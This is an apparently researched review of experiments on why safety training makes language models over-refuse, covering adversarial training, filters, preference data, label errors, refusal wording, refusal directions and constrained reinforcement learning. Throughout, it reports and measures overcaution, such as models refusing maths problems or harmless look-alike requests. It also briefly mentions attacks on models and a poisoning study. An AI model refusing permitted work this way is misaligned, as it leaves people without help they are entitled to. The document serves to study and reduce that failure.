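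| Training | Zephyr-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 98.0% | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| Paraphrases only | 94.0% | 84.4% | 71.6% | 92.0% |
| CAT (embeddings only) | 50.0% | 48.4% | 52.4% | 42.0% |
| MixAT (both) | 74.0% | 40.0% | 40.4% | 47.2% |

Adding embedding attacks to the paraphrases lowered compliance on all four models by 20 to 45 points. R2D2, tested only on Zephyr, had even lower compliance, at 33.6%. These results don't suggest that real attacks are either safer or less safe to train on than unreal ones, because R2D2 and the paraphrases both use real attacks, and only R2D2 did badly.

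The strength of the attacks may explain part of the pattern. At least one of the paper's attacks still worked on 70% to 100% of 40 harmful requests when models were trained only on paraphrases, compared with 7.5% to 25% when they were trained with MixAT. A model that resists more attacks may also refuse more harmless prompts, whether or not its training attacks were realistic. But CAT models answered far fewer harmless prompts than models trained on paraphrases, even though they were about as easy to break.

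XSTest consists of plain requests, so compliance with plain harmful requests is a better guide to its results than compliance under attack. Zephyr, Llama and the larger Qwen complied with 17.5% to 22.5% of plain harmful requests after training on paraphrases, and with none after CAT. Some of CAT's over-refusal is therefore the familiar trade-off between complying with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. This trade-off is harder to see in the smaller Qwen, which complied with two of the 40 plain harmful requests after training on paraphrases and one after CAT, yet its compliance on XSTest differed by 19 points. Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the embeddings, because CAT also ran for 760 training steps and the paraphrase method for 300.

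XSTest may also understate the overcaution caused by training on paraphrases. Its one-sentence prompts are very different from persuasive prose, so it would not reveal whether a model had learned to refuse requests because of their persuasive style, as R2D2 learned to refuse commands. A fair test would need harmless requests written persuasively.

Scores from different papers are not comparable. Yu and colleagues reported 98.0% compliance on XSTest for the Llama-3 model that Sheshadri and colleagues released, while *MixAT* reported 63.6% for the same model. Yu and colleagues used only 100 of the prompts, but that alone cannot explain such a large gap, so the scoring or the deployment settings must have differed.

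In the newest comparison, *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with five methods, including their own, that attack embeddings or activations. Over-refusal on OR-Bench rose in all fifteen cases.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| Latent adversarial training | 21.5% | 38.4% | 4.7% |
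| ReFAT | 16.7% | 29.9% | 3.6% |
| Deep-Refusal | 18.1% | 32.3% | 3.9% |
| DAT | 15.4% | 27.4% | 3.3% |
| Target-free method | 12.5% | 19.5% | 4.2% |

The rise is striking because the researchers had set aside 1,000 borderline OR-Bench prompts for training. ReFAT tripled Llama's refusals here, although it seemed not to increase over-refusal on XSTest. But the table has no row for refusal training without attacks, so the harmful examples alone could account for much of the increase. Chen and colleagues trained a version of Qwen without attacks, but used it to compare robustness, not over-refusal.

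Their own method learns many internal changes at once, each pushing the model towards a different kind of harmful answer. It protected Qwen and Mistral best against all seven attacks in the paper, and it caused the least over-refusal on Qwen and Llama. Training on a wider range of unreal failures therefore did not make Qwen and Llama more cautious than training on a narrow range did. It may even have reduced over-refusal, because a model that sees many kinds of attack is less likely to rely on one superficial sign of danger.

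DAT, the other 2026 method in the table, could also train a model on a judge's false positives. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) start from a harmful answer and have a language model write 1,000 requests that might have led to it. They give each request to the model being trained, score its answers with the StrongREJECT judge, and keep the 16 highest-scoring requests for each harmful behaviour. If one of those requests were harmless and the judge had scored the answer too high, the model would learn to refuse a harmless request. Keeping only the top 16 of 1,000 can make such errors more common in the training data, because the highest scores are more likely to be overestimates, an effect known as the optimizer's curse.

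All these experiments used models from 2023 and 2024 with at most 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems of 2026. Their results show fairly consistently that adversarial training can cause over-refusal, but they differ on whether unreal attacks are the cause. None of the experiments varied only the share of false alarms. Switching from text to embeddings also changes how strong the attacks are, and often the loss, training length or starting model. Hu and colleagues varied how they filtered their generated requests, but the filter relied on a judge's scores, so it changed the share of false alarms by an unknown amount.

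A cleaner experiment would train two copies of the same model, one only on attacks that someone could type and the other only on attacks that no text could reproduce. Both copies would train for the same number of steps on equally strong attacks.

### A filter for violent stories

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied overcaution in a filter. One language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, and a classifier rejected the new sentence if it seemed to introduce an injury, defined as harm at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. The team searched for failures and trained only the classifier on them.

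The failures came from three rounds of attack. Contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier accepted, GPT-3 paraphrased such passages, and contractors then rewrote others with a tool that suggested replacement words. After each round, the team trained a new classifier on all the data so far, keeping the total number of examples the same.

The team wanted the strictest filter that would not spoil the stories, so for each classifier they chose the lowest threshold at which people still liked the filtered text almost as much as the unfiltered text. The thresholds were near 0.2%, and the filter rejected a sentence if the classifier estimated a higher chance of injury than that.

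| Classifier's training data | Threshold | Harmless sentences rejected | Readers' preference for filtered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stories | 0.174% | 25.5% | 49.3% |
| Plus contractors' attacks | 0.208% | 27.0% | 49.6% |
| Plus paraphrases | 0.174% | 27.8% | 49.2% |
| Plus tool-assisted rewrites | 0.18% | 24.5% | 49.4% |

The filter rejected a quarter of harmless sentences, but readers barely noticed any loss of quality (a preference of 50% would mean no loss, and the margins of error are about 0.7 points). Adversarial training had little effect on the rejection rate. With the threshold at 0.174%, the rate rose from 25.5% to 27.8% after two rounds of attack, then fell to slightly below its starting level after the third. Meanwhile, the average time contractors took to find a new failure with the tool doubled from 13 to 26 minutes.

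Quality held up partly because the team chose the thresholds to protect it, and partly because a story can continue in many ways. When the filter rejected a sentence, the generator wrote another, up to 100 times. The filter rejected 50% to 60% of the sentences generated this way, so each accepted sentence took 2 to 2.5 attempts on average. It rejected only about 25% of random passages, so the rejections were concentrated in certain stories, presumably the violent ones. Even for those stories, the generator could usually write an acceptable sentence. A chatbot has fewer alternatives if a judge objects to every good answer about stopping a computer program. Ziegler and colleagues say that strict thresholds still need testing on open-ended tasks in general.

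The generator also never trained on the classifier's outputs, so false alarms could get its sentences discarded without making it write more cautiously. The classifier itself could have learned to be overcautious, and the team deliberately accepted some of this by treating passages that labellers marked "Unsure" as injurious and repeating injurious examples up to five times in training.

The team's search for failures also produced many false alarms. Contractors were supposed to submit only passages they believed described an injury, but people who later labelled the passages found injuries in just 46% of the first round's training examples, 62% of the tool-assisted ones and 21% of the paraphrases. Over the three rounds, about two thirds of the 18,910 supposed failures were not failures according to these labels. This share is rough because adversarial passages tend to be borderline, and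 labellers disagreed on about 10% of those in the test data, compared with 0.4% of ordinary passages.

The team trained the classifiers on the reviewed labels, so most of these false alarms entered training as harmless examples. This may be one reason the rejection rate hardly moved. The team also had nearly everything it needed to measure the effect of false alarms. It could have trained a second classifier on the same passages, with every supposed failure labelled as an injury, and counted how many more harmless sentences that classifier rejected.

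## Fine-tuning experiments on harm labels and refusal data

Redwood trained its classifiers on labels that people had reviewed, but other researchers have trained language models on unreviewed harm scores. Two studies from 2021 examined the results. The models in those studies continued text instead of answering requests, so overcaution appeared as a reduced ability to write about certain groups of people or in certain dialects, rather than as refusals.

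### Toxicity scores as a training filter

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web text, and three more on versions of C4 filtered with Perspective API. This classifier estimates how likely a text is to be toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of a discussion. The strictest filter removed every document that scored above 0.05, leaving 22% of the collection.

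The filter lowered the classifier's toxicity scores. Given a harmless opening, the original model had a 44% chance of producing at least one toxic-scoring continuation in 25 tries, compared with 17% for the most strictly filtered model. The team had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations per model, oversampling those with high scores. The raters also found the filtered models less toxic. But after strong detoxification, most of the continuations that the classifier scored as likely toxic were harmless according to the raters. This follows from the precision formula, because real failures had become rare while the classifier stayed the same.

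The errors also clustered around particular words and dialects. Of the strictest model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". When the researchers prompted this model with tweets, the classifier estimated a 22% chance of a toxic continuation for African-American English and 14% for white-aligned English, the paper's term for the comparison dialect. People who rated 100 continuations in each dialect found little toxicity in either and no clear difference between them.

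When this classifier filters a model's training text, the model gets less of the kinds of text the classifier flags. Welbl and colleagues measured the effect using the loss, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. The original model had nearly the same loss on Wikipedia sentences about actresses (3.414) and actors (3.412). Training on filtered text raised the loss more for actresses than for actors. It also raised the loss more for text about Hispanic Americans than for text about European Americans, and more for tweets in African-American English than for the comparison tweets.

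The team did not train a model on a random 22% of the documents, so some of the general rise may come from training on less text. The differences between groups are harder to explain that way, but they could still arise without false alarms. If abusive pages mention gay people unusually often, even a perfect filter would remove many mentions of gay people.

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested four ways of detoxifying GPT-2, all using comments that crowdworkers had labelled toxic or nontoxic. One method fine-tuned the model on the nontoxic comments. The other three used the labels to steer or select its output without changing its parameters. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model finds a text less probable. With one steering method, perplexity roughly doubled on harmless tweets in white-aligned English but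 rose by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on white-aligned English, and increasing the strength of another steering method raised that ratio to almost 400.

Crowdworkers found the same pattern when they compared how the detoxified models and plain GPT-2 continued 100 half-finished tweets. They rated the detoxified models lower on topic, fluency and style when the tweet was in African-American English. All the detoxified models tended to change the subject.

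Xu and colleagues give two reasons for the damage. First, crowdworkers unfamiliar with African-American English misjudge it as toxic, which produces false positives in the labels. Second, many truly toxic comments are aimed at minorities, so a model can learn to associate an identity with toxicity even from correct labels. The team had discarded comments that between 10% and 50% of annotators labeled "toxic", but this would not remove an error that most annotators shared. Nobody retrained the models on corrected labels, so the study cannot show how much of the damage came from each cause.

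Average loss can also hide this kind of damage. Welbl and colleagues proved that if a filter on a model's output accepts at least a share ε of its samples, it raises the loss per token on a document of n tokens by at most

−(ln ε) / n.

For a 200-token document and a filter that accepts only one sample in a hundred, the limit is 0.023, about 1% of the original model's average loss, so a filter could block nearly everything about actresses and barely change the loss.

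### The same words in preference data

Identity terms caused problems again when developers began training models on people's preferences. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset is a widely used public collection of such preferences. For its harmless part, crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into harmful answers and then marked the more harmful of two responses. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) trained three models on the helpful part alone, on the full dataset, and on a version that excluded prompts containing any of 50 identity terms. It used older models because they had little safety training. The table shows refusal rates on XSTest.

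| Model | Safe prompts, helpful data only | Safe prompts, full data | Safe prompts, no identity terms | Unsafe prompts, full data | Unsafe prompts, no identity terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.1% | 33.7% | 23.2% | 61.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% | 16.0% | 17.2% | 44.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% | 26.0% | 21.4% | 62.5% | 59.3% |

Adding the harmless part raised the refusal rate on safe prompts from almost zero to between 16% and 34%. Removing the identity terms lowered this rate in two of the three models, but refusals of unsafe prompts also fell. The effect was much larger than average for some groups. GPT-2 trained on the full data refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 20% of those that used the word "older".

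These refusals probably have mixed causes. The crowdworkers had no definition of harm, and some submitted questions such as what one would write with alphabet soup. Training a model to be wary of that question is close to training it on a false alarm. But "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmless part of the data than in the helpful part, and a model could learn the association from that imbalance even if every label were correct.

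Preference labels are also easy to misread as reports of harm. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini grade 49,388 pairs from the same dataset, and the model judged 87.2% of the rejected responses safe. A rejected response is only the worse of two, so crowdworkers can correctly reject a safe one, but a developer would be wrong to treat every rejected response as an example of harm. The 87.2% figure is uncertain. GPT-4o-mini called only 6.6% of the preferred responses unsafe, whereas Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 preferred responses from the harmless part of the dataset and called 43.7% of them harmful. The two samples may differ, but probably not by enough to explain that gap.

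### Changing only the labels

Few experiments come close to the direct test, which would add known false alarms to safety data and count refusals of harmless requests. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) flips harm-severity labels at chosen rates before training reward models, then uses three safety benchmarks to evaluate language models trained with those reward models. It tests whether a reward model can still guide training when labels are noisy, not whether the errors make a model overcautious. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) plants poisoned examples in training data at several rates to cause over-refusal, but it studies sabotage rather than mistaken labels.

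In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) trained Google's Gemma-4-12B-it on 443 pairs of answers, changing only which answer in each pair was labeled better. For one set of labels, Llama-3.3-70B judged each answer directly. For the other, Llama filled in a form with details such as the topic of the request, whether it asked for a method, and whether the answer was a refusal. Eight fixed rules then turned the form into a verdict. The two sets agreed on 350 pairs and disagreed on 93 (21%).

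The researchers trained the model five times on each set and tested it on the hard part of OR-Bench and on harmful requests.

| Training labels | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 45.2% | 86.1% |
| Direct judge | 45.6% | 84.8% |
| Form and rules | 40.5% | 85.0% |

Training on the labels from the form lowered over-refusal by about five points, with no detectable difference in refusals of harmful requests. So changing a fifth of the labels can change how cautious a model becomes, even when the prompts and answers stay the same.

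It is less clear whether false alarms explain the difference, because nobody established which of the 93 disputed labels were wrong. In most of the pairs, the form favoured a helpful answer over an unjustified refusal. If that was also true of the disputed pairs, the judge had mostly preferred the refusal, and those labels were false alarms if the form was right. But the form also contained errors. On prompts that people had also annotated, Llama recorded a request for step-by-step instructions 43 times when the human raters saw none, and never missed one that they saw. Under the rules, that error can cause a good answer on a sensitive topic to be labelled "harmful compliance".

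An earlier version of the method introduced errors by having Llama fill in the whole form separately for each answer. In 291 of 481 pairs, Llama described the same request differently depending on which answer it had just read. Labels from that version left over-refusal at 44.6%. Having Llama describe each request once, without seeing any answer, accounts for most of the five-point gain, although the instructions to Llama changed at the same time.

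Training on the judge's labels left Gemma about as cautious as it had been before. This may be weak evidence about training from scratch, since Gemma had already been through Google's safety training and 443 pairs is a small amount of data. Lyu and Rahmani designed the comparison after seeing their main results, and they drew the pairs from ones that the form-based method had selected, so a fresh comparison might give a different figure.

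### Over-refusal from correct refusals

Training on correct refusals produces much larger effects. In 2023, *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, by Bianchi and colleagues, popularised adding a few harmful requests, paired with safe refusals, to ordinary instruction data. According to the summary in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a share of about 5% is often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* also reported that models trained this way could reject harmless requests.

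Lu and colleagues repeated the procedure with 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals of toxic prompts. As training went on, the models refused both toxic prompts and harmless look-alikes more often. For a while, they also became more likely to refuse ordinary requests. Early in training, a small Qwen model's probability of refusing to describe how a hurricane forms reached about 10%.

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied what models learn from the harmless parts of harmful requests. They had GPT-4o remove the harm from each training request and keep everything else. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became a request for help opening one and retrieving documents legally. Xue and colleagues call what is left a refusal trigger.

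They then fine-tuned a version of Llama-3-8B with most of its safety training removed. Before fine-tuning, it refused 3.6% of the triggers. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them, and with ordinary data mixed in, it still refused 71%. Rewording the triggers to be less like the original requests reduced the rate to 45%. The labels were correct throughout, since the requests used in training were harmful.

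The team also compared two kinds of harmless data to mix with the refusals. One was Alpaca, a general set of about 22,000 instructions and answers. The other was a set of only 248 examples built from the triggers, with helpful answers. The table gives refusal rates for the same Llama model. The rates on harmful requests are calculated from the paper's attack success figures.

| Test | Before | Refusals plus Alpaca | Refusals plus triggers |
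|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench, hard part | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| JailbreakBench, harmless part | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| Koala (ordinary chat) | 5% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| SORRY-Bench (harmful requests) | 14.3% | 98.6% | 92.1% |

With Alpaca, the model refused almost every school mathematics problem, an especially clear case of correct labels causing overcaution. The 248 matched examples worked far better against overcaution than 22,000 general ones, though the model complied with a few more harmful requests. According to the paper, its method brought refusals below their starting level, but its figures show this on only a few tests, and over-refusal on OR-Bench more than tripled even with the better data.

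Qwen2.5-7B behaved similarly. Its refusals on the hard part of OR-Bench rose from 10.4% to 99.6% with Alpaca and to 51.6% with the triggers. When the team trained Llama-3 by reinforcement learning, with Alpaca as the harmless data, refusals on OR-Bench were again high, at 98.5%. Refusals in ordinary chat rose only from 5% to 6.7%, so testing the model on everyday conversation would have barely revealed the problem.

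These extreme rates may not be typical of the recipe. Lu and colleagues also used Alpaca as the harmless data, and their three models still answered between 34% and 72% of the hard OR-Bench prompts. The two teams used different starting models, balances between the two kinds of data, and other settings. Xue and colleagues also counted refusals by keyword, a method that earlier comparisons have shown to be unreliable.

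### The wording of a refusal

The wording of refusals in the training data also matters. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split each refusal in a training set into a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a reason. They fine-tuned four models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests, changing only how the responses to the harmful requests were written. They used base models, which had no instruction training, so that refusal behavior learned earlier would not affect the results. The table shows how often two of the models complied with the safe prompts in XSTest and the harmful prompts in MaliciousInstruct.

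| Response to harmful requests in training | Llama-3.1-8B, safe | Llama-3.1-8B, harmful | Mistral-7B, safe | Mistral-7B, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then reason | 39% | 2% | 49% | 0% |
| Statement only | 48% | 2% | 56% | 1% |
| Reason only | 71% | 6% | 75% | 6% |
| Reason that names the request | 80% | 5% | 83% | 8% |

Removing one stock sentence raised Llama's compliance with safe prompts by 32 points, and giving a reason that named the requested act raised it by another nine. The models also complied slightly more often with plain harmful requests. But on four tests with disguised harmful requests, training on reasons alone was on average at least as safe as training on statements with reasons.

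Moving the refusal sentence from the start of the response to the end also raised Llama's compliance with safe prompts, from 39% to 60%. Repetition seems to be part of the problem. When every response to a harmful request began with "Thank you for asking!" and then gave only the reason, compliance was 44%, not much better than with an actual refusal. Using fifteen different refusal sentences instead of a fixed one raised compliance to 55%.

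Kim and Kim also tied the refusal sentence to single words. They used training requests containing "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot", and added the sentence only to responses to requests containing one chosen word. Compliance with harmless requests about shooting fell from 88% to 72% when the chosen word was "shoot", but stayed at 88% or above when it was any of the others. For "kill", compliance fell from 82% to 76%, a difference of only three of the 50 test prompts. For "money", it fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% when any of the other four words was chosen, so most of the drop was not specific to "money".

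If a judge wrongly flags an answer and software replaces it with a stock refusal, the new example contains both a wrong verdict and the kind of wording most likely to make a model refuse other requests. A developer who wrote specific reasons for refusing would probably limit the damage. They might also catch the mistake, because it is hard to write a convincing reason for refusing to explain how to kill a Python process.

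### How a refusal spreads

Lu and colleagues offer a way to estimate how training on one request affects others, which the formulas for false-positive rates left out. For a small training step on a refusal of prompt x, they approximate the change in the probability of refusing another prompt x′ as

ΔP(refusal | x′) ∝ K(x′, x).

K measures how similarly the model's outputs for the two prompts respond to changes in its parameters. If K is large, almost any step that makes the model refuse x also makes it more likely to refuse x′. Lu and colleagues estimated K for 25 toxic, 25 look-alike and 25 ordinary prompts. K was high between toxic and look-alike prompts and stayed high throughout the safety training, so training the model to refuse toxic prompts kept making it more likely to refuse look-alikes.

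Their remedy is to lower K before training the model on any refusals. They first train it to represent toxic and look-alike prompts differently internally, using 500 toxic prompts and 250 look-alikes from XSTest. They then do the usual safety training with the same 1,000 refusals as before. The table compares the results with those of the usual training without the first stage. Safety is the share of responses to harmful prompts that a classifier labeled safe.

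| Model | OR-Bench hard answered, ordinary recipe | OR-Bench hard answered, extra stage | Safety, ordinary recipe | Safety, extra stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% | 83% | 72% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% | 71% | 95% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | 59% | 85% | 93% | 91% |

Compliance on XSTest rose to between 93% and 98%, but the extra stage had trained the models on those prompts, so OR-Bench is the fairer test. Adding the XSTest prompts with helpful answers to the ordinary recipe helped less, raising the larger Qwen model to 53% on OR-Bench and leaving Llama at 59%. The extra stage also worsened the two larger models' answers to general requests, which a GPT-4o-mini judge preferred over those from the ordinary recipe only about 46% of the time.

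The two versions used the same refusal labels, yet over-refusal on OR-Bench fell by 37 points in one model. Most of the over-refusal that the ordinary recipe caused there therefore came from how the model represented the prompts. The method depends on correctly sorting prompts into toxic and look-alike groups. If a look-alike prompt were put in the toxic group, the stage would push it towards the toxic prompts, which is the opposite of what the stage is meant to do.

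### Refusal directions

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, looked for refusal inside already trained models. As in ReFAT, they used the difference in average activations between harmful and ordinary prompts to get a refusal vector, v. Doing the same with look-alike prompts that the model tended to refuse gave them a false-refusal vector, w. Removing a vector means subtracting the part of every activation that points in its direction.

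In Llama-2-7B, removing w made the model answer every test prompt from the hard part of OR-Bench, but compliance with harmful prompts also jumped, from 2.3% to 46.1%. The two kinds of refusal evidently shared much of their machinery. So the team first subtracted from w the part that it had in common with v:

w′ = w − λ(v · w)v,

where v has length one and λ is 1 for full separation. Removing w′ raised compliance on OR-Bench from 14.8% to 65.6%, while compliance with harmful prompts rose only to 3.1%. The gains were smaller in other models. Llama-3-8B went from 27.3% to 47.6%, and its compliance with one set of harmful prompts rose from 3.1% to 6.1%.

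Some over-refusal resembles correct refusal, so this method cannot remove it. When asked how to cut the heads off fish for cooking, Llama-2 still refused with λ at 1. At 0.8 it agreed to help but warned that beheading could harm the fish's health, and at 0.6 it gave the instructions.

Individual words can shift a model's internal state along such a direction. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) appended paired alarming and neutral words to 96 prompts and compared the model's internal states just before it began to answer. Alarming words shifted the state in largely the same direction whatever the prompt. In all eight models, pushing the state in that direction increased refusals, and pushing it the opposite way reduced them.

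They then measured the shift caused by each of 71,583 words in one Qwen model. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crime ranked highest. "Bomb" was at the 97th percentile when they appended it to harmless prompts that the model already tended to refuse, but only at the 70th when they used prompts that it nearly always answered. Adding one of the ten highest-ranked words to a harmless prompt raised refusals by 37 points. Words for style, such as "poetic" and "whimsical", ranked lowest, and adding them reduced refusals of harmful requests too.

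Adding a word may change what a prompt asks for. In nearly all the refusals that followed the addition of one of the ten highest-ranked words, the model treated that word as part of the request. Replacing a word better isolates the effect of vocabulary. When the team replaced one influential word in a refused OR-Bench prompt with a harmless synonym, the refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing an unimportant word changed the rate by at most two points. Vocabulary matters on its own, but a single word usually does not fully explain a refusal.

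Kim and Kim's training experiment suggests where some of this sensitivity to risky-sounding words comes from. They examined which words in 79 safe XSTest prompts most affected the start of Llama's response. After training on refusals that combined a statement with reasons, the most influential words were risky-sounding in 61% of the prompts. After training on refusals that gave only reasons, this happened in none of them. The training refusals were correct in both versions, so a model's strong internal reaction to "kill" is no sign that anyone mislabelled a request containing the word. Training on false alarms would presumably produce the same reaction.

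### Learning to say "I don't know"

A model can also be timid by claiming not to know or understand. Chehbouni and colleagues found that 44.5% of the preferred responses they read from Anthropic's harmless data were harmless only because the model had failed, such as by misunderstanding the question or writing nonsense. Crowdworkers had sensibly preferred these responses to toxic ones. After training on the full dataset, GPT-2 used the word "sorry" in 20% of its outputs, compared with 0.1% after training on the helpful part, and often said that it did not understand.

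Training a model to admit ignorance can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose a developer asks a model each question once and uses "I don't know" as the training target wherever the answer was wrong. A model that gets a question right 60% of the time has a 40% chance of failing that single attempt. The answer is correctly marked wrong, but it is a false alarm if the developer takes it as proof that the model cannot answer the question.

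If the model learns to say "I don't know" to 40% of such questions, regardless of whether its answer would have been right, its share of correct answers falls from 60% to 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. A model that could tell its good attempts from its bad ones would lose fewer correct answers, because it would abstain mainly when it was about to be wrong. The developer can reduce mislabelling by asking each question ten times and labelling it unknown only after six or more wrong answers. The chance of mislabelling such a question then falls from 40% to about 17%. For a question that the model gets right 90% of the time, it falls from 10% to less than one in 6,000.

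### How much false alarms could add

High over-refusal after safety training is poor evidence of false alarms in the training data, since correct refusals can raise it to almost 100%. False alarms can still add to it, and Lu and colleagues' approximation gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose 3% of the 1,000 refusals in a training set are false alarms about look-alike prompts, and each affects other look-alikes twice as strongly as a correct refusal does. The false alarms then account for 60 of 1,030 units of pressure to refuse look-alikes, or about 6%. If two thirds of the refusals were false alarms, as with the supposed failures that Redwood collected before review, they would account for 80%.

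The factor of two is a guess, and the average hides clustering by topic. Few harmful requests resemble a question about stopping a computer program, so a handful of false alarms on that topic could create most of the pressure to refuse such questions while adding little overall. Lyu and Rahmani's five percentage points, out of a refusal rate of about 45%, are compatible with a modest overall effect, but they measure disagreement between two imperfect sets of labels.

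False alarms may also account for a larger share of over-refusal in commercial models than in these experiments. Many of the experiments trained models on refusals with few or no helpful answers to similar harmless requests, and adding such answers removed much of the over-refusal. Developers who already add them have reduced the over-refusal that comes from one-sided data. False alarms would be harder to offset this way, because they train the model to refuse the same requests that the added examples train it to answer.

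## Experiments in reinforcement learning with mistaken danger signals

In a simulator, the programmers decide what counts as dangerous, so they can train one agent on the true danger signal and another on a mistaken one, then compare how much useful work each does. With language models, researchers can only compare one imperfect set of labels with another, because no one knows the true harm of every answer.

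Most of these experiments use constrained reinforcement learning, which keeps the cost, a separate measure of danger, under a limit. A common method, PPO-Lagrangian, trains the agent to maximise

reward − λ × (cost − limit).

The software raises the weight λ while the agent's cost is over the limit and lowers it when the cost is under.

Suppose a delivery robot must keep its danger score at or below 10. Its usual route should score 8, but a faulty sensor adds 4 for a harmless corridor. The measured score is therefore 12, and λ, the penalty weight, rises until the robot has cut it to 10. The robot will first give up whatever loses the least reward per point of measured danger. That may be the corridor or a truly dangerous stretch of road, and in the second case the false alarm makes the robot safer as well as less useful.

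### One bad moment marks a whole run

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) studies a case where false alarms arise even though the evaluator makes no mistakes. Its method, RLSF, is for dangers that are hard to define in code, such as aggressive lane changes. An evaluator watches a recorded run in segments and marks a segment unsafe if the agent was in an unsafe state at any point in it. The software must then infer which states were unsafe.

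The direct approach estimates the probability that each state is safe and multiplies these probabilities to get the probability that the whole segment is safe. Over a long segment, the product shrinks towards zero, which makes training unstable. To avoid this, RLSF gives every state its segment's label and trains a classifier to predict that label from the state.

Suppose a state occurs g times in segments marked safe and b times in segments marked unsafe. If p is the classifier's estimate that the state is safe, its loss on that state is

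−g log p − b log(1 − p).

The loss is lowest where g/p = b/(1 − p), which gives

p = g / (g + b).

The software assigns a cost of 1 to any state with p below one half and a cost of 0 to the rest. A truly unsafe state makes every segment that contains it unsafe, so its p is 0 and the cost of 1 is correct. A safe state can occur in both safe and unsafe segments. If it occurs in 20 safe segments and 30 unsafe ones, p is 0.4 and the software wrongly treats it as dangerous.

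The errors therefore only raise the estimated cost. A policy's estimated cost equals its true cost plus its visits to safe states that the classifier has wrongly flagged, with later visits counting for less. If the estimated cost is within the limit, the true cost must be too. But a policy that never enters danger can still exceed the limit by passing through wrongly flagged states, so the agent will learn to avoid those states. The guarantee assumes that the evaluator labels every segment correctly, that every state appears in the feedback, and that the classifier matches the ratios exactly.

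Long segments make the problem much worse. If each step has an independent 1% chance of being unsafe, a safe state in a segment of 70 or more steps is more likely than not to share that segment with an unsafe one, so the classifier will tend to flag every safe state. Real dangers bunch together, so 70 steps is only a rough guide. Chirra and colleagues met an extreme case in a driving simulator, where an untrained agent drove so badly that the evaluator would have had to mark every long segment unsafe. They used single-step segments there, which remove the bias but require a label for every step.

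They also expect the errors to shrink with more data. However, more runs of the same behaviour would only confirm a ratio of 0.4. The ratio improves if the agent learns to pass through the state without meeting danger elsewhere in the segment, but an agent that avoids the state never produces such runs. RLSF could add to the problem because, to save labour, it shows the evaluator only runs with enough states that are new to the feedback data. A state that already has a wrong label therefore does not prompt another review.

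### What the learned cost did to the agents

Chirra and colleagues compared agents trained on the learned cost with agents trained on the true cost. The evaluator was a script that had access to the true cost. The table shows five of their eleven tasks.

| Task | Each label covers | Return, true cost (best run) | Return, learned cost (mean) | Learned as share of true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | Whole episode | 45.26 | 36.42 | 80% |
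| Car Circle | Whole episode | 14.34 | 9.37 | 65% |
| Walker2d | Whole episode | 2,947 | 2,783 | 94% |
| Point Goal | One step | 26.16 | 24.65 | 94% |
| Point Push | One step | 6.00 | 2.68 | 45% |

The low return in Car Circle may not be due entirely to overcaution, because the comparison is between the mean of six runs with the learned cost and the best run with the true cost. Some shortfall would appear even if the two cost functions were identical. The two largest shortfalls in the study were in Point Push and Car Push, where single-step labels rule out inherited errors. The agents with the learned cost were not always more cautious either. In Point Circle they broke the safety rule on 1.9% of steps, compared with 0.4% for the best agent with the true cost. The guarantee covers only policies that meet the limit under the learned cost, and a neural network matches the ratios only approximately.

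A second experiment gives a fairer comparison because both columns are now means of three runs. The team used the cost functions learned with Point, a simple simulated robot, to train Doggo, which has a different body, on the same tasks.

| Task | Return, true cost | Return, learned cost | Danger, true cost | Danger, learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doggo Circle | 2.69 | 2.00 | 0.63% of steps | 0.18% of steps |
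| Doggo Goal | 1.45 | 1.20 | 40.86 (limit 40) | 37.31 (limit 40) |

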